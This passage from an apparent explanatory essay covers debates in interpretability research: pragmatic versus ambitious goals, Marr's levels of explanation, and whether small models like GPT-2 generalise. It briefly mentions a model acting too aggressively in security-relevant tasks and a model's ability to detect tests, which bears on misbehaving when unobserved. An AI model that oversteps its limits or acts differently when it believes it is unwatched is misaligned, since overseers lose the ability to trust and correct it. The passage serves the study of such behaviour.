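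As of 2026, neither side has prevailed. Barez and colleagues list pragmatic and ambitious interpretability as two of six orientations in current research. Others include studying training and having models interpret themselves. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* maintains that people can build advanced AI systems they understand, a goal in which the company has a commercial interest. Joshi and colleagues accept that success on a proxy task has value, but argue that predicting when that success will carry over to new situations requires causal assumptions.

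Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, using probes, dictionary features and plain-English descriptions of activations side by side. According to Astral Codex Ten, the company's researchers found that features for security risks were active when the model acted too aggressively. Suppressing these features made the model more aggressive, apparently because it had been using them to recognise actions it should avoid. The features' label was accurate but didn't show how the model used them. The pragmatic method of trying the intervention exposed the mistake of assuming that the features drove the aggression, and explaining the result required a claim about their role in the computation.

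### Disagreements of fact and of purpose

Whether a network runs an algorithm that people can state is a question of fact, and the answer may differ between behaviours. The transformer that adds by rotating circles has such an algorithm, at least in outline. A model's choice between two almost equally good words may have none, just as a driver in one of Hendrycks and Hiscott's examples cannot say why he chose one parking space over the next. More experiments can settle this case by case, if researchers restrict their alignment maps and compare them with random networks.

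Which of Marr's levels to study depends on what the explanation is for. A direction that suppresses a model's detection of tests may be enough to find out whether the model misbehaves when it doesn't detect one. Researchers would need to know much more about the algorithm to be confident that the model has no other way of detecting tests. Those who want to remove the ability altogether also need to understand the implementation, because they have to change the weights. Researchers with these different aims can agree on every experimental result and still recommend different work.

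Gao and the DeepMind team differ partly in purpose, since the team prioritises work that could be useful within about ten years. But they also make conflicting predictions. Gao expects that researchers who fully understood GPT-1 would learn a great deal about how to make GPT-2 understandable, and so on to larger models. The DeepMind team thinks that models as small as GPT-2 Small are so unlike current systems that researchers can easily end up studying quirks that don't generalise.
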